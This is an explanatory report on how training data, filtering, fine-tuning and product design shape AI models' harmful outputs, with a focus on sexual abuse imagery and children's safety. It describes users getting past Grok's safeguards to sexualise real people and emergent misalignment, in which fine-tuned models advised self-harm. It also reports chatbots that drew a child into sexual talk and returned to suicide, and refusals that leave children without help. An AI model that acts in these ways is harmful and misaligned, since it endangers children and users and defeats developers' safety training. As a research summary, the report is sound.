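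The formula shows why better training data may offer little protection even if it greatly reduces *r*. Suppose the target is a harmless picture, such as a giraffe on a bicycle, and *r* is 1%. A user who makes 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting the picture. If better data halves *r* to 0.5%, that chance falls to 39%. After 500 requests, however, the chance only falls from 99% to 92%, so halving *r* would hinder casual users but make little difference to persistent ones.

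Nobody has run this experiment with CSAM, and nobody lawfully could, because it would require training a model on abuse images and then generating more to count them. Creţu and colleagues therefore used a harmless substitute. The UK government has moved to let designated bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test AI models, but testing a finished model can establish only what it produces, not which training examples made that possible.

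On the available evidence, most of a general model's ability to produce CSAM probably comes from lawful material. The abuse images in web-scale datasets may have added to that ability, but nobody has measured by how much. Abuse images have a much clearer role in fine-tuning, where offenders deliberately choose them to reproduce particular victims or acts. Removing abuse images from pretraining data is still necessary for the sake of the people they show, even if it barely changes what the model can do.

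### What hotlines can count

Hotlines see the combined result of these processes. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a 2025 figure of 4,586, which fits the organisation's published total of 8,029 images and videos for that year once the videos are subtracted. The reason for the 74-image discrepancy is unclear, but it is too small to affect the trend.

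Children are also reporting more of this material. By October 2026, Report Remove, which helps young people get explicit images of themselves taken down, had received more reports of faked or altered images that year than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

These counts depend on whether analysts can tell that an image is AI-generated. They look for signs such as obvious mistakes, as Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) explains. Mistakes are becoming rarer, and the Internet Watch Foundation says its analysts sometimes identify a fake only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. If they do not know the child, they may mistake a convincing fake for a photograph. The figures may therefore miss some of the growth in AI-generated CSAM.

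AI-generated images also remain a small share of the files in online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. Thorn sampled files from these communities and found in June 2023 that less than 1% were photorealistic AI-generated CSAM. In a later sample, the share was still around 1%, but 83% of the AI-generated images looked photorealistic, up from 66%.

None of these figures can be traced to a training dataset, because the picture itself doesn't show which examples the model learned from. The image file or add-on model sometimes includes data identifying the software or the training images, but the Internet Watch Foundation notes that this data is often missing. Even if investigators can identify the original model, its developers may have kept their dataset private, a hobbyist may have added adult content, and the offender may have supplied pictures of a particular child. The analysts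 cannot tell which of these contributions made the image possible.

The Internet Watch Foundation attributes the rise in the figures since 2023 to tools becoming more available and easier to use. That could raise the figures even if every new dataset were cleaner than the last, so the rise is poor evidence that training data has become worse.

### The Grok image-editing scandal

In the Grok scandal of early 2026, the number of harmful images changed within weeks, too fast for training data to be a likely explanation. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. It had been able to generate images since 2024 and edit them since spring 2025. In July 2025, xAI introduced a model that was better at preserving a person's face in an edited picture. On 23 and 24 December, xAI gave X users a button for editing images on the site, including those posted by others.

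Within days, large numbers of people were using Grok to undress or sexualise real people, including children. X Corp. and X.AI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that some users had deliberately got round the safeguards (*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). When people sent requests to Grok's account in a public thread, it posted the resulting picture in that thread. On 28 December the account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls, giving their estimated ages as 12 to 16.

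The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as at least 23,000 CSAM images, which goes further than the estimate because some legal definitions of CSAM do not cover every sexualised image of a child. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the number but concluded that such images were present, which the companies did not deny.

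A second nonprofit, AI Forensics, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, but that share had fallen to almost 10% by 13–14 January.

Between the two samples, on 8 January, xAI blocked Grok's public account from producing sexualised images of identifiable people and restricted image generation through that account to paying subscribers. It also refined the classifiers that check for prohibited content. It did not report retraining the image model. Some of the decline may have had other causes, such as users losing interest or growing wary after the press coverage, and minimal clothing is only a rough indicator of abuse. Even so, a fall from over half to a tenth in two weeks is strong evidence that access and filtering largely determine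 how much harmful material a model produces.

Training data still explains part of what happened. To replace a person's clothes convincingly, the model must have learned what bodies look like with few clothes on, and no product decision could have given it that knowledge. The victim's likeness came from the photograph the user chose, so Grok could sexualise a child who had never appeared in its training data. No public finding establishes whether that data contained CSAM, and the scandal can be explained without it.

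The companies could have found the weaknesses in their safeguards before launch. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk in its privacy assessment and did not consider that many users might make them. xAI also saw no need to assess Grok's public account separately, although that account published its images to everyone in a thread. X Corp., which runs the social network, had assessed an earlier image model but did not update its assessment for the new one until March 2026. The companies had filters and lists of known abuse images, but such lists do not include newly generated images.

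In June 2026 the commissioner found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law by failing to obtain valid consent and deploying the tool without proper risk assessment or robust safeguards. X Corp. said its changes had roughly halved violations involving unwanted sexual content, but the commissioner objected that it never gave the original number. He recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could prove their safeguards worked. They refused, saying they were already taking all reasonable steps, but agreed to other measures, including annual independent audits. The commissioner has no power to force them to comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

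Investigations in the UK and the EU have not yet produced findings. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January 2026 and in October narrowed it to X's duties concerning illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission said it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle still described that investigation as a test of the EU's ability to enforce its rules. All three regulators have focused on how the companies deployed Grok, and none has announced an examination of the data xAI used to train it.

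## How does harmful text shape a chatbot, and does filtering it out help?

Researchers cannot lawfully train an image model on abuse images to measure their effect, but they can lawfully run this kind of experiment with most harmful text. They can train one language model on text that includes insults or dangerous advice and another on text with less of it, then compare what the two models write. The results so far do not show that training on the cleanest text produces the safest chatbot.

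### Harmful text in web collections

Language models learn largely from filtered copies of the Common Crawl web archive. One of the best known, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), contains 365 million pages from an April 2019 snapshot. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word from a list of offensive words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without this filter and found that it had removed about 30 million pages.

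*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) examined what such filters leave behind, using a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered collection. It looked for five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Within each category, it separated "topical" pages that discuss a subject, such as clinical guidance on eating disorders, from "toxic" pages that promote the harm, such as a forum that encourages anorexia.

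| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic, all categories | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, all categories | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

If 2.1% of its pages are toxic, C4 would contain about 7.7 million toxic pages despite its word list. Both filtered collections have much less toxic sexual content than Common Crawl, but FineWeb has a larger share of text that encourages self-harm. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts account for 91% of the toxic material in that category. One likely reason for the larger share is that word lists can catch the vocabulary of pornography, but people can encourage self-starvation in ordinary words. Another likely reason is that quality filters remove shopping pages and similar clutter, which raises the share of everything that remains.

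These percentages are rough because a language model, GPT-4o, labelled the three million pages rather than people. The researchers first tested its instructions on 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged as toxic really were. For self-inflicted harm, only 59% of the flagged pages were toxic, and the test included just 12 toxic pages of that type. The researchers had also chosen test pages unusually rich in harmful content, so a larger share of the flagged pages will be false alarms on the ordinary web. The audit covered only English, and its published breakdown does not separate sexual text about minors from other sexual text.

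### How developers filter text, and what they lose

Developers usually begin with the check that takes the least computation, which looks only at a page's web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reused an adult-content list of about 3.7 million entries from a collection that schools use to control internet access. Blocking whole sites avoids processing their pages, but it also discards harmless ones. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a decision to block many harmless websites rather than risk missing harmful ones.

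Word lists filter pages by the words in the text, regardless of their meaning. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 pages that C4's list had removed and grouped them by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read a small sample of these, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of pages in the English that the researchers' software associated with white Americans.

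The list includes the word "sex", and a single match removes the whole page. It would almost certainly remove pages that explain consent to teenagers or tell a child how to report sexual abuse, though Dodge and colleagues did not count either kind. An adult's grooming messages might stay in, since they can consist entirely of compliments and questions about school. Dodge and colleagues recommended that dataset makers stop using word lists to filter web text.

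A classifier uses context, so it can keep some of the pages that a word list would remove. Mendu and colleagues trained one to reproduce GPT-4o's labels and kept it small enough to run on very large collections. It found 81% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic, and 88% of the sexual ones. At that overall rate, it would miss about 1.5 million of the estimated 7.7 million toxic pages in C4. It did worst on hate and violence, where it found only 44% of the pages and often labelled news reports of hateful statements as hate. It could make the same mistake with a survivor's account of abuse, which describes the harm in detail without promoting it. The researchers tested the classifier against GPT-4o's labels instead of human ones, so these scores measure how well it reproduces GPT-4o's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

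Some developers rewrite harmful pages instead of deleting them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored how harmful web pages were with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as little harmful text as possible. A language model then rewrote moderately harmful pages as lectures, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. The most harmful pages became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. Finally, they had a model turn these dialogues into articles on moral questions.

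Rewriting keeps the subject but can lose the details. In one published example, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child, and the published part mentions neither the city nor the year. A survivor's advice to other survivors could lose its practical value in the same way. Training a model on too many refusals may cause it to turn away a child who describes being abused, because the child may use the same words as someone requesting sexual material. Maini and colleagues tested for excessive refusal with 300 harmless requests that looked harmful and found no increase, though their introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness.

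At least one developer still relies on fairly general filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit content before training, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Developers could share much of this filtering work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that filters for material such as CSAM are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having such material in its data.

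### From harmful text to harmful replies

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Mendu and colleagues gave six such models the openings of more than 10,000 passages from web pages. The continuation was toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic, compared with 12% when the opening was harmless or merely discussed a sensitive subject. The researchers cut each passage where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversation. The gap still illustrates how a model picks up harmful tendencies from its training text. A model trained on many pro-anorexia forums has learned how their posts usually continue, so a user who writes like a forum member is more likely to get that kind of reply.

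Developers then train the model to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. This can make harmful replies rare without removing what the model learned earlier. Maini and colleagues showed this with a small model (1.7 billion parameters) trained on ordinary web text. Before safety training, it complied with 44% of harmful prompts. Safety training reduced that rate to a low level, but it almost quadrupled, to 38.8%, after the researchers fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems. Mathematics problems do not teach a model to help with fraud or violence, so the tendency must have survived the safety training.

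Models differ in how easily fine-tuning on harmless data weakens their safety. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a common set of harmless instructions severely weakened safety in Qwen2.5 but caused no obvious loss in Llama 3. Filtering can help at this stage too. Removing the 20% of harmless-looking examples ranked most likely to weaken safety reduced the damage in most cases.

Companies that make products for children often fine-tune another developer's model on their own material, such as homework help or stories. These results suggest that this could weaken the model's safety training even if every example were suitable for a child. The company would not notice unless it repeated the safety tests afterwards.

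### Does cleaner pretraining text make a safer model?

If safety training only hides a tendency, the obvious remedy is to keep the model from learning it. Maini and colleagues trained versions of their model on different mixtures of text, gave them all the same safety training and mathematics problems, and measured how often each version complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
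|---|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest pages did not help. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. Their experiment does not rule out other explanations, such as the narrower range of subjects in the remaining pages. The result is reasonable evidence that strict filtering was not enough to make this model safe. It is only weak evidence that strict filtering makes a model more dangerous, because the experiment compared two small models and the gap between them was five percentage points.

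The 8.4% figure that the researchers often quote reflects both better training text and a filter applied as the model writes. They inserted a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining, so the model learned to associate the marker with harmful content. When the finished model wrote a reply, their software repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations that were most likely to lead to the marker. Choosing better text alone lowered compliance to 20.0% at best, about half the original rate. Adding the markers only during later fine-tuning left compliance at about 30%, which again suggests that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to correct afterwards.

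In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abusive posts. Of the several methods they then tried for making the models less toxic, the most effective was steering, in which software alters the model's internal activity while it writes to push it away from patterns associated with toxicity. The table gives average toxicity on one of their two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

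| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With any of these corrections, the 4chan model became less toxic than the C4 model. Li and colleagues attribute this to models' limited internal space. A concept that is rare in the training data becomes mixed up with others, so suppressing it damages unrelated abilities. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly, and steering can target it more precisely. Weak steering of the 4chan model worked better than strong steering of the C4 model and did less damage to general language ability. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan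 text and then declined.

Li and colleagues' comparison is less clean than their paper's title suggests. They treat C4 as almost free of toxic text, but Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of it is toxic, so the experiment compared a little toxic text with a lot. The toxicity Li and colleagues measured was mainly abuse aimed at social groups, and nobody knows whether sexual or self-harm text would have the same effect. The benefit also depends on steering, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out. They would then have the more toxic of the two models.

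Both experiments indicate that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to avoid producing it. Maini and colleagues trained their model on rewritten versions of such text, which seems safer for a model that others will download. Neither experiment supports training on unaltered web text.

Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge than against toxic language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining text. The models stayed resistant to learning this material even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of it. This is probably because a model cannot easily work out a laboratory procedure it has never read, whereas it can assemble an insult from everyday language. According to *Shaping capabilities with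 token-level data filtering* (2026), if developers remove a whole subject, a model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text to refuse requests about that subject. This distinction is less useful for toxicity because toxic and harmless text largely use the same words.

This suggests that filtering could protect children more from detailed suicide methods in a chatbot's replies than from sexual role-play or manipulative flattery, which a model can put together from ordinary romantic and friendly writing. Researchers have not tested this directly.

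*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety-focused text generally helped most when introduced at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding artificial text about well-behaved AI systems complemented later safety training, had little effect on general abilities and did not obviously require filtering the rest of the data. Adding good examples may therefore be cheaper than finding every bad one. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial chatbots, partly because pretraining experiments are expensive and slow, as the *Singapore Consensus* notes.

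### How a little bad text can spread in fine-tuning

With text, as with images, a small amount of bad material can have a larger effect in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, and told some users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If it were common, a company could make a children's chatbot dangerous by fine-tuning it on a flawed dataset about an apparently unrelated subject.

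Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They compared models trained on flawed code with models trained on secure code to exclude the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs. The original study's best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, also overstated the effect because it came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting answers. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the figure was 6%.

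In most of the affected models, misalignment appeared only after the model had largely learned the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein could prevent it in five of seven cases by stopping the training early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models worse on the general test, and stopping early never prevented this without a larger loss of task learning. Some of that test concerned people's safety, so part of the effect may come from the models applying what they learned from the medical advice to a related subject. The medical result is more relevant to children's products, because their training data is more likely to contain bad advice about health or relationships than insecure code.

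The largest comparison so far suggests that small models are also vulnerable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. They tested for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, abusive language, dangerous content and excessive agreement with the user, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the models' average deterioration ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, while the controls barely changed.

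Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how badly it was affected, and their worst affected model had only 14 billion parameters. This conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion that models below 70 billion parameters are largely safe, but the choice of data explains some of the disagreement. Flawed code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions in Domingues and colleagues' models either. Most of the damage came from other datasets, such as those containing false or flattering answers. Two of the extreme results also need caution, because the worst affected model had lost some general ability, which can look like misconduct, and the model that hardly changed has an unusual design, so the fine-tuning method may not have reached all of it.

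Retraining a misaligned model on good examples is less certain to work than early results implied. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. About 40 good examples seemed to correct the model, and more bad advice no longer had much effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid correction largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. A company that retrains a faulty chatbot on a few good examples could likewise believe it has fixed the problem when it hasn't.

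Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. One theory is that pretraining teaches the model a general pattern of how malicious or careless people write, and that fine-tuning on any example of it strengthens the whole pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterward. Better pretraining text has not prevented the problem. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Tice and colleagues tried four mixtures of pretraining data, and narrow fine-tuning caused misalignment with all of them, including the mixture that had produced the best-behaved model before fine-tuning.

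### Text written for children

None of the pretraining and fine-tuning experiments above measured harm to children. Maini and colleagues used standard harmful requests, Li and colleagues measured abusive language, and researchers studying emergent misalignment ask general questions about topics such as violence or deception. When researchers pose as children, they generally test finished chatbots, whose training text is rarely public.

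Harmful text about sex, dieting and suicide is probably common enough in web collections for a model to learn from it, and safety training may leave the resulting tendencies in place. These tendencies could affect children as easily as adults. It is much less certain how often they do, or whether a filter that halves compliance with fraud requests would also halve sexual replies to minors. The filters also keep text that is unsuitable only for children, such as a sensible diet plan for an overweight adult.

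A different approach is to start from text written for children. In *KidLM*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) collected 286,000 documents, with about 50 million words, from 21 sources such as news sites for young readers. They checked each source by hand and preferred sites where editors or moderators review the content. Where a site labelled its articles by school grade, they aimed to include only those up to sixth grade, or about age 12. They also removed personal information and articles that a site had marked as possibly inappropriate.

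They argue that ordinary chatbots reflect adults at every stage of training, including fine-tuning, for which adults write example answers. In two well-known projects that published their contributors' ages, all contributors were 18 or older and most were under 35.

Nayeem and Rafiei used their collection to continue training an existing language model, which then predicted the wording of second-grade texts more accurately. They also had it complete phrases about 151 social groups. The average toxicity score, where higher means less toxic, rose from 53.8 to 65.3. The score for tone improved only modestly, from 19.9 to 27.7, until the researchers changed the training method to concentrate on words characteristic of children's writing, which raised the score to 62.4. Much of the improvement in tone therefore came from the method, not from the text alone.

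The resulting model has 125 million parameters and fills in missing words, so it cannot hold a conversation with a child. Nayeem and Rafiei's collection could be useful for fine-tuning a modern chatbot but is too small to pretrain one; C4 is about 2,300 times as large. The age limit also excludes most writing for teenagers, and children's news sites probably publish little on the subjects where teenagers most need careful answers, such as sex, self-harm and abuse at home.

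## What do chatbots say to children, and can it be traced to training data?

Researchers rarely see real conversations between children and chatbots. The companies keep the records, and studies of minors often need a parent's consent, which tends to leave out the children at greatest risk, as Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency obtained real messages that pupils had sent to school chatbots, 282 in one science class and 26,525 to a general teaching assistant. Many of the questions were about sex. One pupil asked for pornographic websites and received a list, and another received a sexual story about a person who was probably a classmate. One wrote that their mother had called them a mistake, and asked if she was right. The logs did not identify pupils, so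 the researchers could not tell how many children had sent such messages.

Most other evidence comes from researchers who write messages a child might send, or who have a language model play the child.

### Tests with simulated children

Khoo and colleagues wrote 299 questions, some adapted from the school logs, on subjects such as sex, self-harm, drugs and dangerous stunts. They put the questions to six models under four sets of system instructions, the text a developer places before a conversation to set the model's role. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the questions when its role was a teaching assistant for children, and 56.2% when its role was helping 12-year-olds with mathematics. Adding an instruction to that second role to answer nothing irrelevant raised the refusal rate to 97.0%.

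The last figure is weak evidence of safety, because a chatbot that discusses only mathematics also refuses harmless questions about other subjects. When the researchers added a reminder to be safe and age-appropriate, all six models refused less often. The reminder may have led the models to attempt careful answers instead. The test counts these as failures because the judge, another language model, recorded only whether a reply refused the question or referred the child to somebody better qualified.

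Other researchers chose different ages, judges and measures of safety. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) adapted many of its questions from tests designed for adults and used trained people to mark the answers. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write or adapt questions for three age groups, the youngest from birth to six. *LLM Safety for Children* (Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) used a lightly restricted model to play 560 children with different personalities and interests. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) based its questions on situations that parents and teachers had described online. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the scenarios and a language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges.

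| Test | Size | Ages | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues | 299 questions, 6 models | 12, or "children" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Refused 4.3% to 97.0% of questions |
| Jiao and colleagues | 200 questions, 8 models | 7–12 and 13–17 | Trained people | 71.5% to 95.0% of replies safe |
| Xing and colleagues | 1,283 questions, 47 models | 0–18 | Qwen-2.5 or psychologists (the paper gives both) | 3.26 to 4.61 out of 5 |
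| Rath and colleagues | 560 conversations, 6 models | Under 18 | GPT-4o | Harmful reply in 29.6% of conversations for Llama, the safest family |
| Arif and colleagues | 500 questions, 13 models | 7–11 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5 when nothing indicated a child |
| Mock and colleagues | 983 scenario versions, 18 chatbots | 13–17 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Failed 43.3% of safety checks |

These scores are not comparable, partly because the tests treat refusals differently. In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a program that answered every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal passed 99.9% of the time. Arif and colleagues instead marked down refusals that gave the child no guidance, and found this fault in 83.8% of replies about self-harm. A version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, scored highest in Xing and colleagues' test. Rath and colleagues found that much of the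 safety of the Llama 2 models they tested came from refusing to answer, so refusals may partly explain the high score.

Rath and colleagues also simulated 560 adults. Across the six models, 75.4% of the simulated children's conversations about sex contained a harmful reply, compared with 16.7% of the adults'. For self-harm, the figures were 55.4% and 28.8%. These differences do not necessarily mean that the models treated children worse. The researchers generated the adults' requests separately, so the two groups asked different things, and some answers are harmful only to children.

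The best evidence on recent chatbots comes from Mock and colleagues, whose study scored 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria. Without special instructions, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scoring was strict, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of the same scenario. When the simulated teenager objected to a limit the chatbot had set, failure rates on drug misuse and mental health diagnosis rose by about 12 percentage points.

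Chatbots that reliably refuse to help adults target children can still respond badly to a child. Only four of the twelve categories in CAREBench concern a child using the chatbot. Claude Fable 5 almost never failed in several of the other categories, but it failed on 26% of prompts in which a child used it as a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependency. GPT-5.5 failed on 44% of the emotional dependency prompts.

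### What a simulated child cannot show

Researchers deliberately choose risky scenarios, so Mock and colleagues' 43.3% is not the chance that a real teenager receives an unsafe reply. Only the chatbot companies have the conversations needed to estimate that chance. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin asks them to share anonymised data for this purpose.

A simulated child may also be unlike a real one. Clinicians rated Mock and colleagues' simulated teenager "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked its messages. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) compared its simulated children with records of real children's speech. Such a comparison can show that a simulation sounds like a child, but not that it would trust a chatbot or follow its advice as a child might.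 A simulated conversation of twenty exchanges also cannot reproduce an attachment that grows over months.

The judges add further uncertainty. Mock and colleagues' judge matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of those cases concerned whether a criterion applied. It agreed with them less closely on how good the replies were, which the researchers could check on only 58 judgments. People also disagree with each other, as two parents who marked the same 30 CAREBench prompts agreed 78% of the time.

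Cha and colleagues question what these tests count as safe. They showed chatbot replies to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. The practitioners wanted chatbots to find out more about a child's situation and direct the child to human help. They also thought some replies with no prohibited content could still do harm. Cha and colleagues argue that a refusal can discourage a child already reluctant to ask for help. They also criticise Khoo and colleagues for treating a question about the effects of heavy drinking at a party as one a chatbot should refuse.

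Telling a child to talk to an adult is not always safe. Arif and colleagues examined 65 chatbot replies to children a relative might be harming. About a quarter told the child to talk to a parent or family member without making sure that this person was not the one causing the harm. Only 31% clearly recommended someone outside the family or otherwise uninvolved.

Most of these researchers tested models directly, without the filters, age settings and parental controls that a company may add to its app. KORA, the project behind Herlin's results, now also tests finished apps as a child would use them. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Google's AI search with more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Even on these accounts, the AI features completed homework assignments and explained how to make deepfakes that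 could be used for bullying, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026).

### The Garcia lawsuit

None of these tests examined training data, but one mother directly blamed it in a lawsuit over her son's death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to file a wrongful death suit against an AI company.

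Garcia's complaint alleged that the app was defective partly because of "Garbage In, Garbage Out", the idea that bad data produces bad outputs. According to the law blog Privacy World, the complaint described training datasets known for toxic conversations, sexually explicit material and possibly CSAM. It also alleged, "on information and belief", that the company had used Setzer's own conversations to train its product. Plaintiffs use that phrase for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

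Much of the complaint concerned product decisions. Garcia alleged that the characters insisted they were real people, that they had sexual conversations with Setzer although he had mentioned his age, and that one kept returning to suicide after he had raised it. She also alleged that the app had no effective barrier for minors and had an app-store rating of 12 and over until about July 2024. She listed seven safer designs the company could have chosen, including an adults-only service, parental controls and less human-like characters. None of the seven involved cleaner training data, although she asked the court for "algorithmic disgorgement", which can require a company to delete models built with improperly obtained data.

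The companies denied responsibility. Google and Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that there was no legal basis for accusing them of wrongdoing, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to continue and said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

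Garcia told the court that the issue was the chatbot's design, and that the defendants knew, or should have known, it would behave this way (Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*). She could have won on that argument without proving what was in the training data. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the case ended without a trial. No court decided whether the training data contributed to Setzer's death, and the allegations about that data remain unproven.

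### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In Garcia's case, outsiders had little information about how the developer trained its model. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document that revealed part of how Meta trained its chatbots. The document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training them. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

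Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples wrong and contrary to the company's policies, and acknowledged that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent.

Written rules like these influence a model through the contractors who write example answers for fine-tuning or rate the model's own answers. If the rules permit a romantic answer to a child, a rater who follows them will not give that answer a lower rating for being romantic.

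Developers use many thousands of these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A preference for romantic answers can therefore spread to the chatbot's replies to messages that no rater saw. Developers may also train their output filters on the same rules, and those filters would let romantic answers through.

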